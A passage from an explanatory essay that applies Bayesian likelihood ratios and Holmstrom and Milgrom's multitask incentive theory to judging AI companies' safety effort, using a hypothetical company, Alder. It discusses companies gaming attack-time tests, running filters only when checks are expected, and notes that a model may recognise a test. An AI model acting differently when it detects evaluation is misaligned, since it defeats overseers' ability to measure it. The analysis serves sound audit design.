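For a public rating, the simple average is still the better choice, because a hospital can check the arithmetic and see what to work on. A latent-variable model would be even less suitable for AI companies. CMS had more than 3,000 hospitals from which to estimate loadings, while the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. Many of the signs also depend on what companies publish, so the model might measure openness rather than safety effort. It makes more sense to state how much each sign counts and let readers disagree.

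### An estimate for Alder

Suppose an investor wants to know whether Alder makes a high safety effort, meaning that at least 10% of its research staff and computing power go to safety, or a low one. The investor starts at even odds and finds three signs:

- Independent specialists needed more than five hours to defeat Alder's safeguards.
- Alder publishes many safety papers.
- Alder has a good grade in an index that relies on published documents.

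A sign's strength is its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the sign if effort is high divided by the chance of seeing it if effort is low. If 60% of high-effort companies and 20% of low-effort companies would hold out for five hours, the attack time has a ratio of 3. The investor gives the papers and the grade a ratio of 2 each.

If the three signs are independent among companies with the same level of effort, the investor can multiply the ratios:

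$$1 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12.$$

The odds are 12 to 1, a 92% chance that Alder makes a high effort.

But the papers and the grade may both reflect that Alder discloses a lot. If companies with many papers are equally likely to get a good grade whatever their effort, the grade adds no evidence about effort, so its ratio should be 1. The odds of high effort are then 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The overlap could also be partial. Among companies with many papers, perhaps 78% of the high-effort ones and 60% of the low-effort ones get a good grade. The grade then has a ratio of 1.3, and the odds are 7.8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Going from 92% to 86% nearly doubles the chance that Alder makes a low effort, from 8% to 14%.

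Then the investor learns that half of Alder's safety researchers left last year and that Alder hasn't replaced them. If this happens at 10% of high-effort companies and 40% of low-effort ones, the ratio is 1/4.

| Evidence | Grade is independent of papers | Grade repeats papers |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable signs | 12 to 1 (92%) | 6 to 1 (86%) |
| The same signs and the departures | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |

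Double counting now makes a difference of 15 percentage points instead of six.

### What the investor should report

A figure of 92% would be too precise, because nobody has measured these ratios. To measure them, researchers would need many companies whose effort auditors had already established. Until then, the investor can try less favourable values. Starting odds of 1 to 3, with ratios of 2 for the attack time and 1.5 for the papers and grade together, give even odds. An honest report would therefore put the chance of high effort between 50% and 92% before the departures, and between 20% and 75% after them. If Alder won't disclose whether it replaced the researchers, the investor can calculate the result for both cases, as with the bounds for missing answers in an index.

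Another sign from Alder's website would hardly narrow this range. Attack times and publication counts at least have different sources of error, since attack times depend on the testers' luck and publication counts on Alder's publicity. Audited payroll records would help more than either, because they don't share these errors.

The investor should also write down in advance what would lower the estimate. If a long attack time counts in Alder's favour, a short one has to count against it. At even odds, the investor should expect to see a long attack time 40% of the time, which would raise the estimate to 75%. The other 60% of the time, the estimate should fall to 33%. The average is still 50%:

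$$0.4 \times 75\% + 0.6 \times 33.3\% = 50\%.$$

An investor who welcomes the good results and explains away the bad ones will end up too confident about every company.

All these percentages are about effort, not harm. Attack time is relevant to both, so it is easy to count twice. An investor who infers high effort from a long attack time, and low harm from that effort, can't add the attack time again as separate evidence of low harm.

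### When companies know what counts

The ratio of 3 for attack time applies only if companies aren't preparing for the test. If investors start to rely on it, low-effort companies will prepare too. If 90% of high-effort companies and 75% of low-effort ones then hold out for five hours, the ratio drops to 1.2. Alder's three favourable signs would then give odds of only 4.8 to 1 (83%), or 2.4 to 1 (71%) if the grade just repeats information from the papers.

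Rewarding a sign can also draw effort away from work that the sign doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. It discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics of the proposal expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

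In a simple version of their model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. The worker does some of both even without a bonus, as many teachers and safety engineers would. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for each extra unit of the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more work on each task is worth to the employer. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an hour of either task is worth $100 to the employer. If an extra hour on the measured task takes 0.6 hours from the other, the best bonus is $40. If it takes a full hour, the best bonus is zero. If the unmeasured task is also worth more than the measured one, the employer would do best to discourage the measured task.

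Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a related result about a building contractor. The best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time, if two conditions hold. The job must be worthless without some quality the owner can't measure, such as attention to detail, and that quality must compete fully with speed for the contractor's attention.

If a large customer started choosing suppliers by attack time, Alder might move engineers from monitoring the AI systems that only its staff use and have them work on resisting outside testers' attacks. BP created a similar incentive at Texas City when it made the injury rate the only safety measure in its bonus formula.

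Some people will cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

The argument is weaker when work on one task also helps with another. If Alder's engineers build a monitoring tool to pass outside tests and it also works on internal systems, rewarding attack time improves both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker has strong incentives for the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker does the rest. Alder could give its internal monitoring team a separate budget that doesn't depend on test results, though managers could still cut that budget to pay for the tested work.

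### Making signs harder to game

Testers could change what they measure. Suppose they announce ten subjects, wait until Alder has finished its safeguards, and then draw two at random. Alder couldn't raise its score by moving engineers to the subjects it knows will count. But as the hospital ratings show, changing what counts makes it hard for a company to tell whether a lower score means worse work, and for outsiders to compare one year with the next. Drawing subjects at random also doesn't help measure work that nobody knows how to test.

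Unannounced checks are good at catching safeguards that exist mainly for show. Suppose Alder runs an expensive filter on only one day in five, including every day when it expects a check. It passes all scheduled checks, but it would pass three checks on random days only 0.8% of the time. Small lapses are harder to catch, since a filter that runs on nine days in ten would pass all three 73% of the time. The auditors would also need permanent access, which a company may refuse, and a model may recognise a test even when its developer doesn't know the test is happening.

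An outsider could instead look for signs that are expensive to fake. Suppose a two-month delay for safety testing would cost Alder and Birch $50 million each in lost sales and earn each of them $40 million in reputation. Alder also values the extra testing at $20 million, so it delays its product. Birch doesn't value the testing, so it releases on time, and the delay distinguishes the two companies. If delays impressed customers enough to raise the reputation gain to $60 million, both companies would delay, and an outsider could no longer tell them apart this way. Losing $50 million is also a much smaller sacrifice for a rich company than for a poor one, and not every delay is for safety.

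Unannounced checks are probably the most useful of these remedies, because the easiest way to pass a check that could come any day is to keep the safeguards running. But they still don't reward work that nobody can test. Where that work matters, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is a reason to weaken the rewards for everything else. For example, a customer could require a minimum attack time instead of paying more for every extra hour.
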